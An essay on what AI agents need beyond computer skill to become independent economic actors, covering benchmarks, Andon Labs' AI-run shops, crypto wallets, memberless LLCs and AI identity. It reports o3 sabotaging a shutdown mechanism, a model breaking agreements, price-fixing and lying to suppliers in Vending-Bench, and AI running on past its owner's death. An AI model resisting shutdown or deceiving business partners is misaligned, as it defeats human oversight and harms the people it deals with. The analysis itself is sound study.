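# What an AI needs beyond computer skill to act as an independent economic actor

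## What computer skill provides and what it leaves out

An economic actor is a person or organisation that earns money, owns things, spends and makes contracts. Humans do this, as do the companies, charities and states they run. Software has so far been one of the things they own. But AI agents are programs that can take an instruction, work out a plan and carry it out over many steps, and some can now do much of the work that people are paid to do at a computer.

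How well an AI system works is a separate question from whether it could become an economic actor. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms use in production, while developers have turned towards agents that enter into transactions. They quote an instruction that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. Following it would take great skill, but whoever gives the instruction also provides the money, sets the goal and tells the system when to start. That person must still settle whose name goes on the seller's account and who keeps the money earned.

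### How well AI systems use computers

Computer use means operating ordinary software as a human worker does, through a screen, keyboard and mouse or equivalent tools. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early commercial example that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser. The skill matters commercially because most office software is designed for human users, and an AI that can operate it doesn't need a special connection to each program.

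OSWorld is a popular benchmark for this skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes OSWorld's original tasks as simple, realistic chores such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. The best AI systems can now do most of these tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the short tasks, the top score had reached 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

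In June 2026, XLANG Lab and collaborators introduced 108 much longer jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, up from roughly two minutes. To file an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to follow a tutorial, operate an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs.

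Later headline figures look far higher, mostly because they measure something else. Epoch AI explains that full completion counts a job only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies. A job has about 27 checkpoints on average. If they were weighted equally, an agent that missed one would score about 96% on the partial measure and zero on the strict one. Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on the partial measure. According to Tabbit's summary of the results, the 72.6% that OpenAI announced for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 was also a partial score, and it covered only the offline tasks in an August revision of the test. It can't sensibly be compared with the 20.6%, and it is only loosely comparable with the 54.8%.

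Scores have still improved. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial. That is more than double the June figure, though a second entry for the same model with the same listed settings scored 31.4%, and Snorkel AI does not explain the gap. The newest scores are again partial. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at 89.3% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, without a full-completion score. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the model to 9 November. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%, but OpenAI released a successor on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for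 Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

When agents fail at computer tasks, clicking is rarely the problem. In the June tests, agents dropped constraints the user had stated, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors, and full completion fell towards zero on the longest jobs. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents perform significantly worse than humans on long tasks in a newer test that also covers phones. Such failures are a problem for a business that has to run for months without supervision.

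Suppose developers fix all of this and an agent gets a perfect score on OSWorld 2.0. Each job begins with a user's goal and a workspace that the testers have filled with that user's accounts, files and past messages. In the expense claim, for example, the money is owed to an employee. The agent would have shown that it can do the employee's paperwork, but not whether it could hold a bank account or have expenses of its own to claim.

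### What counts as independent

Independent economic agency means earning, owning, spending and contracting on one's own account, with no other party able to end the activity at will by withdrawing its support. This definition does not require consciousness. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) similarly treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons. They argue that communities can split the bundle and let an AI make contracts without first deciding whether it is conscious.

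Several familiar roles resemble that of an independent economic actor. A tool has no account of its own, and its user takes the proceeds. An employee earns wages, but the profit or loss on the business belongs to the employer. A legal agent, such as a buyer whom a gallery sends to an auction, makes deals for someone else (the principal), and the principal owes the price. Computer scientists use "agent" more broadly, for any program that plans and acts, whether or not it represents anyone. Courts treat a company as a legal person, able to hold rights and duties in its own name, so it can own the money that its staff bring in.

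Most AI agents now work as tools or as something close to a legal agent. Hadfield and Koh discuss the "proxy consumer", an AI that recommends or buys things for a human. Even if it chooses freely among shops, it spends the human's money on goods for the human. That human is its sponsor, meaning the person or organisation that supplies an AI with money, accounts, legal standing or goals.

Two tests help distinguish skilled work for a sponsor from independent activity. One is the account test, which is based on who keeps the gains and who bears the losses. An independent AI must do both. If a sponsor covers every shortfall and can take back the balance, the account is the sponsor's, even if the ledger calls the money "the AI's profits". An AI with no assets cannot bear a loss, so its losses fall on the sponsor or an unpaid supplier.

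The withdrawal test identifies who can end the activity by withdrawing support. Every business depends on banks, landlords and power companies, so a party counts only if the actor couldn't replace it. A shopkeeper whose bank closes the account can open another one elsewhere, so the bank can't end the shop at will. But an AI usually can't replace a sponsor that cancels its card, server and logins.

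Whether someone else can shut an actor down and whether it acts on its own account are separate tests, and an actor can pass one without passing the other. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI designed to earn enough money to pay its own server costs, which keeps running for years after its owner has died. No sponsor remains to shut it down, but it is much less clear whose account it acts on. The AI controls the money in the practical sense that it can spend it, but ownership is a claim that courts enforce, and under present law the money would more likely belong to the dead owner's heirs. (Leibo and colleagues are mainly worried about what happens when this AI does harm and nobody can find a responsible person.) A shopkeeper whose whole business depends on a licence from one brand is in the opposite position. The shopkeeper keeps the profits and bears the losses, but the brand can end the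 business by cancelling the licence.

### The five elements

Passing both tests takes more than computer skill. Five further elements go into it:

- Capital is money or other assets that the AI can spend and can lose.
- Legal identity is a name under which registrars, banks and courts will recognise a holder of rights and duties.
- The power to contract is the ability to make agreements that courts will enforce.
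- Persistent objectives are goals that outlast a single task or session and keep directing new choices.
- Self-initiated action is action that no one requested at the time and whose content the AI chose.

An AI can use an element it lacks if someone else provides it. For example, someone who assigns an agent to order office supplies gives it a payment card, a login and an instruction because it needs them to do the job, without anyone deciding to make it independent. Default supply is when sponsors or institutions provide an element in this way, as a normal part of deployment. It is the main reason an AI can look like a business owner while having almost nothing of its own.

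The binding constraint is the missing element that would increase independent activity most if it were supplied and nothing else changed. For example, a restaurant with a kitchen and food but no cook would gain nothing from a second oven. Development economists have formal tests for finding such constraints in national economies, but the basic idea is enough here. An element that sponsors supply by default is unlikely to be the binding constraint for an AI with a sponsor, but it may well be for an AI without one.

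### An AI that sells translations

The table lists, in rough order, the steps of a business in which an AI sells translations of product manuals over the internet. The AI is assumed to use a computer as well as any person and to translate to a professional standard. "Signature" covers any act of agreement that binds somebody, including ticking a box. Details differ between countries.

| Step | What it needs besides computer skill |
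|---|---|
| Resolve to open a translation business | A decision to begin |
| Study the market, choose languages and prices | Nothing further |
| Register a domain | Money, a legal name, a signature |
| Rent a server and pay for the AI's own computing | Money, a legal name, a signature |
| Build the website | Nothing further |
| Register the business, where the law requires it | A legal name, a signature, often money |
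| Open a bank or payment account | A legal name, a signature |
| Advertise | Money |
| Answer enquiries and quote a price | Nothing further |
| Agree terms with a customer | A legal name, a signature |
| Translate, check and deliver the manual | Nothing further |
| Send the invoice and collect payment | A legal name |
| Refund a customer or answer a legal claim | Money, a legal name |
| Keep the books | Nothing further |
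| Carry on through a slow month, decide what to do with the profit | A standing goal |
| File a tax return and pay the tax | Money, a legal name, a signature |

Five of the sixteen steps need only computer skill, and they take up nearly all the hours of work. Half the steps need a legal name, and most of those take a few minutes each. Getting better at computer work therefore does little to remove the legal obstacles. For example, the AI can fill in a domain registrar's form, but it has no legal name of its own to enter as the registrant. It could enter a borrowed or invented name, and the form might be accepted, but the domain would then belong to somebody else or be registered under a false name.

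A willing sponsor can remove most of these obstacles in an afternoon. She registers the domain in her own name, links her card, opens the payment account and tells the AI to win orders and fulfil them. The AI may then do all of the daily work, and a customer might never deal with anyone else. But the customers' contracts are with her, the revenue goes to her account, and the tax authority writes to her. If she cancels the card, the site goes offline when the next server bill is due. The AI therefore fails both tests, however good its translations are.

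The decision to begin and the standing goal are easy to overlook because no official asks for them. A sponsor supplies both in the first instruction. Without a sponsor, somebody or something has to choose translation as the business and still want it to survive after a month with no orders.

### Three hard cases

A trading bot fails both tests, even though it buys and sells all day without anyone approving the individual trades and may follow the same strategy for years with large sums at its disposal. The brokerage account is in its owner's name, and the owner takes the profits, owes the broker for the losses, and can switch the bot off at any time. Spending large sums without supervision is therefore not enough for independent agency. If the owner dies and the bot trades on unnoticed, it passes the withdrawal test only until the broker freezes the account, and the gains in the meantime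 go to the estate.

The salaried employee with no savings is a harder case because she seems to fail the withdrawal test. Her employer can end her income, and she has no capital to fall back on. But she would lose only the job. She would keep her legal name, her power to contract and the wages already in her account, and she could sell her work to another firm the next week. An AI whose operator drops it has no standing to apply anywhere else. So independence takes very little capital, provided that the other elements are in place. The test is also a matter of degree, since the employee comes much closer to failing it if her visa depends on one employer or her town has only one.

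A company whose managers are all replaceable passes the account test, because the company itself owns the revenue and owes the debts. Until it pays a dividend, the money belongs to the company rather than its shareholders, and its creditors can claim it. On the withdrawal test, no manager can end the business by resigning, because the board hires another. The shareholders can wind the company up if enough of them agree, so a firm with thousands of small owners is more independent than one with a single owner who can close it alone.

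A company can therefore replace its managers and remain independent, which makes it risky to infer anything about an AI manager from the company's independence. If the translation business were a company and the AI managed it day to day, the company would own the domain, the contracts and the profits. The board could replace the AI with a rival model over a weekend, and the AI would keep none of those assets.

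## Capital, and whether an AI can earn its keep

An AI that manages a business can handle a lot of money without owning any of it. Luna, an AI agent, has more or less run Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. It told Sherwood News that it owns and operates the shop, but News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) traces ownership to a company wholly owned by Andon Labs, the start-up behind Luna. If Andon Labs closed the shop, Luna would have no claim to the money in the till.

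### Control and ownership

People often control things they don't own, or own things they don't control. A cashier controls the till but doesn't own it, and a toddler who inherits a house owns it but can't sell it. Ownership matters most when something goes wrong, because an owner can sue to recover stolen money. An owner can also offer an asset as security for a loan. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person, Pearson points out that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, so an AI can at most control them.

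A bank account keeps control and ownership close together, because the bank checks who the customer is before it opens the account. The AI may know the password, but the account has a person's or a company's name on it. A cryptocurrency wallet works differently:

1. A program generates a long random number, the private key, and calculates a public key and an address from it.
2. A ledger, which many computers maintain jointly, records how much money sits at that address.
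3. To spend the money, the program signs a payment with the private key.
4. The other computers check the signature against the public key and, if it matches, record the payment.

A cryptocurrency payment needs only a signature made with the wallet's key, so an AI that holds the key can spend the money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that this would let agents take part in the economy from the moment they start running, without a bank or a government document. It would also allow very small payments, such as a tenth of a cent for one answer from an AI model, which would be impractical by card because the processor charges at least 30 cents.

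Xu, an advocate of these systems, describes such agents as capable of owning assets, but holding the key to a wallet doesn't make an AI the owner of the coins in it. Courts in many countries treat cryptocurrency as property, so somebody can own the coins even when only the AI can move them. If a thief copied the key and emptied the wallet, the AI couldn't sue. A human or a company would have to, and the court would want to know which one had owned the coins. The owner would most likely be whoever deployed the AI or put the money in.

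The AI's control is also insecure, because anyone who administers the server that stores its private key may be able to copy the key. Xu suggests keeping keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. This would make it hard for a sponsor to take the money back, but she could still stop paying for the server. The coins would then remain at the address, and neither she nor the AI could spend them.

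Money outside the legal system is less useful too. Pearson observes that its holder can't buy property with it, enforce contracts or leave it safely with an intermediary. An AI could pay a person to open an account on its behalf, but the law would normally treat that person as the account's owner, and the AI would have no legal remedy if they kept the money.

### Where the capital could come from

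A new business can get money from an endowment, its own earnings, gifts or credit. If the money moves through the banking system, a legal owner has to receive it. An AI with a crypto wallet can receive the first three without a legal owner, but mostly can't get credit that way.

Nearly every AI-run business has begun with an endowment, which is starting money from a sponsor. This is legally simple because the sponsor usually still owns the money. She lets the AI spend it and remains entitled to whatever is left. If she wants to give up her claim, she can't transfer it to the AI, because the law doesn't recognise an AI as a recipient. Gifts from strangers have the same problem. A donor can send cryptocurrency to an AI's wallet in seconds, but a legal gift needs a recipient who can own it.

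An AI's earnings depend on how customers pay. Card payments and bank transfers go to an account holder with a legal name. Cryptocurrency can go straight to the AI, but many customers want an invoice from an identifiable seller and somewhere to complain if the goods don't arrive.

Credit is the hardest to get, because a lender wants either a borrower to sue or property to seize. Xu accepts that agents with no assets would get no credit under the usual rules. He proposes that they pledge their reputation, a public score based on past work, so that an agent that defaults loses future business. This would deter an agent with a long and valuable record from defaulting, but one with a poor record could abandon it and start again under a new key, which takes less than a second to generate.

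AI agents have already tried to borrow. Luna applied for credit while setting up its shop, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Any lender would in practice have been lending to the company behind Luna. Customers who pay in advance are also lending, and an AI can arrange that more easily. One of Andon Labs' vending agents offered customers credits tied to its happy-hour price, which Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes as effectively a loan with abysmal interest.

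### The Roman peculium

People who couldn't own anything ran businesses long before software existed. In Roman law, whatever a slave acquired belonged to the master. But many masters let a slave manage a fund called the peculium, which could include cash, stock, tools or even other slaves. A slave could use it to run a business for years with little supervision, though the master still owned the fund and could take it back.

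To give merchants a reason to trade with slaves, whom they couldn't sue, Roman magistrates let them sue the master for up to the value of the peculium, minus what the slave owed him. A merchant could decide how much credit to give by estimating the size of the peculium, and the master could back a business without risking his entire estate, somewhat as a shareholder can today. But the master owed the whole debt if he had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of a shop.

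An AI with a budget and a company card is in a similar position to a Roman slave who traded with his master's money. It doesn't own the money it trades with, and its sponsor keeps the gains and can withdraw the rest. The Roman case suggests that a trader can do a lot of business without legal personhood, as long as creditors can sue somebody else. The comparison applies only to the property rules, since the slaves were people whom their masters held by force.

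Slaves who managed a peculium were also people, with their own reasons to make the fund grow. Some bought their freedom with their savings, and a master who freed a slave during his own lifetime often let him keep the peculium. The manager could then become an owner, which no legal system currently allows an AI to do. Merchants also dealt with the same person over time, whereas Andon Labs will change the model behind its shop as better ones come out, according to its co-founder in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A modern sponsor would normally set up a company to limit her liability, since just giving an AI a small budget doesn't limit it.

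A slave with an empty peculium could still work, because his master fed him whether or not the business was doing well. But when an AI's fund runs out, it can't do anything unless someone else pays for its computing.

### Cash and compute

An AI running a business needs working cash for stock, advertising and refunds. It also needs compute, the processor time it runs on, which a sponsor usually rents by the hour or by the token (a piece of text, often shorter than a word). A shopkeeper who runs out of cash can still try to sell the remaining stock, but an AI that runs out of compute can't answer customers, so it can't earn the money to start again. Somebody else can pay to restart it if its files have been kept, and storing them costs very little.

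Buying a server would reduce this rent and provide an asset. But the server would need electricity, repairs and a building, and someone other than the AI would legally own it. Xu instead proposes a market in which owners of processors list their spare capacity and agents bid for it with cryptocurrency they have earned. No human would have to handle the payments, though the agents would still have to earn enough to make them.

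Pearson doubts that great skill would guarantee that an AI could earn its keep. Equally skilled agents would compete with each other, which would push down the price of their work and push up the price of compute. I find this argument most convincing for copies of a single model, since new copies can enter a market as soon as the first one makes money there. It applies less to an agent with something the others can't easily copy, such as a long-standing customer list.

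### How long the money lasts

Suppose an AI has reserves K, monthly costs C and monthly revenue R. If R is below C, the money lasts

K / (C − R) months.

An AI with $5,000 in reserve, monthly costs of $900 and monthly revenue of $400 loses $500 a month, so its reserve lasts ten months. Another $5,000 of capital would extend this to twenty months. Raising revenue to $650 would do the same, since the AI would then lose $250 a month. At $900 of revenue, it would cover its costs and, on average, need no new capital.

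C has to include all costs: compute, goods, rent, wages, fees, tax and errors. If the AI makes a $500 mistake every five months, perhaps by ordering stock that nobody wants, its costs rise by an average of $100 a month. The $5,000 then lasts a little over eight months, and breaking even takes $1,000 of revenue rather than $900.

The timing of errors matters as well as their average cost. If an AI earns $1,000 a month and has ordinary costs of $900, a single $1,500 mistake uses up fifteen months of surplus. If its reserves are below $1,500 when the bill arrives, it can't pay.

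Sponsors often pay some of an AI's costs (C), which makes its business look financially stronger than it is. An AI supports itself only if its revenue (R) would still cover C without the sponsor paying for the server, the premises and the staff who fix its mistakes.

### Project Vend

The best-known real test began in early 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. The companies told it, in instructions that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

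The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, which caused the largest single drop in the shop's value. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

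These mistakes cost little in an office shop, but they should be counted in C. The setup also removed some ordinary difficulties. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails.

A second phase used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and went considerably better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers with software, and check prices in a browser. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple procedure that made the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

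The company also added an AI chief executive, which was less successful. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

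This is the strongest evidence that an AI can run a real business at a trading profit, but it comes from the company that makes the model, and the customers were colleagues who had grown tired of trying to trick the agent. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked another of these machines into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Even in Anthropic's offices, both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that US law bans onion futures. A fine or lawsuit over such a mistake could cost more than a snack fridge earns in a year.

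In an August 2025 report, Andon Labs said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. The second phase of Project Vend improves on that. But to support itself, the shop would have to pay for its compute and all the human work behind it, as well as make a margin on snacks.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench, which came before the office shop. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the average final bank balance over five runs.

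*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. An agent that misses ten days of payments is bankrupt. The instructions also price compute at $100 per million output tokens. A run produces 60 to 100 million of them, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000, or 12 to 20 times the starting money.

The newest results come from a version in which several agents compete on the same street. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance by the end of July 2026, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is over 22 times the starting money. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the ordinary version, or roughly $206 a day for 302 days. Opus 5's balance was less than a fifth of that, but the estimate is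 for an agent without rivals.

A program calculates a simulated profit from rules about prices, weather and seasons. The figure is useful for comparing models and testing whether they can pursue one task over thousands of messages. But the simulated business has no landlord or tax office, and an agent can behave in ways that would be expensive in real life. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements with competitors and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Some of those agreements fixed prices, which is illegal in most countries. A real business that did this could lose its suppliers and face legal claims, so I expect the same strategy to earn less outside the simulation.

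### A shop and a café

Andon Market is a much larger test than the office fridge. Andon Labs gave Luna, which runs on Claude models, $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The firm also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. Luna chose the stock, found painters, posted job advertisements and interviewed about twenty people. It predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely.

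After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained and the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the AI. An SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot also reports that about $60,000 remained, but says revenue fell far short of the cost of tokens. Either the sales figure or the AI bill may therefore be substantially wrong.

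The run-out formula gives a rough estimate of how long this can continue. The budget fell by about $8,000 a month, so the remaining $60,000 would last seven and a half months from September. This assumes the AI bill comes out of the budget, which isn't clear. If Andon Labs pays it separately, the true loss is about $12,000 a month, and the $60,000 would last five months.

Revenue of $20,000 over five months is about $130 a day. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to the Bloomberg story. That estimate looks low if it refers to sales, since rent alone is about $250 a day and the shop also has to pay for goods and wages.

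The shop would lose money even if Anthropic provided the AI's compute for free. Compute costs roughly $4,000 a month, about half as much as the rent, so it isn't the main problem. A human manager might also have struggled with this location and rent, but nobody has run the same shop with a human in charge. Still, on these figures, Luna hasn't come close to supporting itself, let alone the business.

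Some of Luna's errors clearly made things worse. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle, scheduled too few staff for busy weekends and charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after the firm prompted it to look for the policy, and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

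People disagree about how much Luna decides. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the firm's shops as having no human decision-makers, according to *Fortune* (2026). The *SFGate* reporter thought humans still had to rubber-stamp everything, and a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself. I suspect Luna makes most of the routine decisions, while the staff compensate for the bad ones.

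Andon Labs' café in Stockholm started with less money and spent it faster. An agent called Mona, then running on Google's Gemini, received $21,000 in April 2026. By 12 May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of this went on set-up, but some went on 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Willison (2026) also notes the egg order. Andon Labs blames the model's limited memory, because Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text it could process at once.

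A newer model didn't fix the business. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days its token bill equalled or exceeded its takings. In the summer, Mona had noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste and had stopped ordering fresh food, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). This cut the waste, but customers who came in for lunch left again. The café had less than $5,000 of its budget left in May and was still open six months later, so either its losses shrank a great deal or someone put in more money.

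The table shows what humans contributed in each case.

| Business | Money | Premises and accounts | Physical work | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Starting balance | Office space, fridges, checkout and software; in phase two, a human check before every purchase | Restocking and deliveries | Staff stopped the onion contract and removed an employee whom Claudius had declared chief executive |
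| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, simulated | Simulated | Simulated | None |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | Lease, permits and company card | Shop staff, formally employed by Andon Labs | Andon Labs corrected breaches of labour rules and handled the dismissal |
| Andon Café | $21,000 | The café's premises; Mona arranged electricity, internet and supplier accounts | Baristas | Baristas caught ordering mistakes; engineers changed the model |

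### The AI that pays its own server bills

An AI without a sponsor, including the one that Leibo and colleagues imagine outliving its owner, would have to obtain all of this some other way. A very simple version of that AI needs hardly any intelligence. A website that shows advertisements and automatically pays a small hosting bill could outlast its owner until the bank froze the account or the card expired. It costs almost nothing to run and requires few decisions.

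An AI that actively runs a business costs more and has more ways to fail. It would need customers willing to pay into a wallet, and a compute provider willing to accept cryptocurrency from a customer with no legal name. If the developer withdrew its model, the AI would have to move to another. It would also have to notice its own mistakes, since no employee would be there to explain them. Each of these seems possible, but no experiment so far has tested them together, and humans still did much of this work in the real shops.

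However, an AI doesn't have to break even to outlive its owner. Suppose it has $5,000 in reserve and costs of $900 a month, and competition pushes its revenue down to $800 a month. It loses $100 a month, so its reserve will last more than four years. The untraceable harm that worries Leibo and colleagues could therefore arise well before any AI can cover its costs.

Their proposed remedy comes from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software. A court can seize the money if it is held by a bank or cryptocurrency exchange that obeys court orders. If the money is at a cryptocurrency address whose key only the AI holds, the court may have to seize the server instead.

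An AI may also have very little to seize. Pearson cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that liability deters someone only up to the value of the assets they could lose, which is one reason some proposals for AI-run companies include minimum capital. A ship may be worth millions, but an AI that spends nearly everything it earns on compute might have a few thousand dollars. If a court took that money, the victim would recover only a small part of a large loss, and the AI would stop running when its next server bill came due.

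## Legal identity and how an AI borrows it

Nobody can sue an AI itself, so a claimant who wants a court to seize an AI's money has to find a person or company behind it to name as the defendant. Banks, registrars and tax offices have a similar problem because they need to name whoever holds the account, domain or debt.

### A bundle of powers

Legal personality is the status of being a legal person. The main powers it gives are to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans, or natural persons, have legal personality from birth. Companies, charities and cities are juristic persons, which get it from a statute or a registration. A juristic person needs someone else to act for it, for example by signing cheques.

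A person or company can have some of these powers without the others. A child can own a house, but she usually needs an adult to bring a lawsuit for her, and she can back out of most contracts. If a company from one US state does business in another without registering there, its customers can usually sue it in the local courts, but it can't sue them until it registers. A company can own a patent but can't be the inventor, because only a natural person can be one. American, British and European patent offices refused to accept an AI called DABUS as an inventor for the same reason.

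A legislature could therefore, in principle, give an AI any of these powers without the rest. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes what an AI could do if the law recognised it as a person inside a data cooperative. It could own data, vote on proposals, sign licences and owe duties to the other members, who could sue it for breaching those duties. Some combinations of powers would be of little use. For example, if people could sue an AI that couldn't own anything, it would have nothing to pay them with.

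### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Similarly, a dog's licence tag leads the authorities to its owner but may not show which of her two dogs bit the postman.

A story set in 2030 illustrates the difference between thin and thick identity. You let an AI assistant speed up your home internet, and it starts seventeen copies of itself. The copies consult models from other companies, some of which exist only for the length of the job. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because your network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. The logs contain the name of one AI that authorised the connection, but nobody admits to having run it. Thin identity would let the FBI trace that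 AI to the human who started it, while thick identity would let them determine whether the seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen, and whether the other companies' models belonged to the same group.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI needs to be identified even if there is always a human behind it, because the human often can't predict or watch what the AI does. They compare this to employment, where a court can hold both the employee and the employer liable for a wrong. A penalty deters an AI only if it hinders that AI's own goals, so the court has to penalise the right AI.

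Their example of blaming the wrong agent is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will confess to what Betty did and give Betty her savings before the court can take them. A court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could behave like either pair, and they may be hard to tell apart from the outside.

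Copying makes this harder because a developer can duplicate only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the weights and the instructions, or both along with the entire conversation so far. Two complete copies start out the same and begin to differ with the next message each receives. Replacement causes the opposite problem. Mona, the café agent, kept its name and job when engineers changed the model behind it. Thin identity is easy here, since Andon Labs is responsible for Mona throughout, but it is much less clear whether the café has had one AI manager or two.

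There is a little evidence on how models treat copies of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that they had no other copies and would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. This may mean that some models see a surviving copy as a continuation of themselves. But the added text was also more dramatic than the original, and the models could have been reacting to that.

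Thick identity also has a commercial use. A lender who relies on an AI's record needs to know that the AI applying for the loan is the one that earned the record, and Xu's proposal for reputation-backed credit requires this. Most AI businesses today can operate with thin identity because a sponsor signs everything on their behalf.

### A company with no members

The simplest way to get an AI a legal identity is to put it in charge of something that already has one. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this could leave no human in the company at all. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, a US form whose owners are called members and generally aren't liable for its debts. The members can set most of the company's rules themselves in a contract, the operating agreement. In outline, the plan works like this:

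1. A human registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. She transfers money to the company, and perhaps the server and the software too.
4. She resigns as a member, and nobody replaces her.

If this works, the company remains a legal person. It owns the money, makes contracts and can sue, while the AI makes every decision. The AI still isn't a legal person. The board of the translation business could vote to replace the AI, but this company has no shareholders or board, so nobody can.

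The fourth step is the contentious one. Many states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which an operating agreement can override. Someone who doubts his reading could set up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. He argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company could avoid a ban by moving its registration elsewhere. He expected such companies to do best at crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Arbel and colleagues report that LoPucki favoured a ban. They think governments could limit such moves by controlling access to American markets and computing power.

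A 2023 essay in *Science* co-written by John Nay brought the idea to a wider audience. Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, and co-authors (2026) restate its claim that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. The claim is careful because a statute that doesn't mention AI leaves the question to the first judge who has to decide it.

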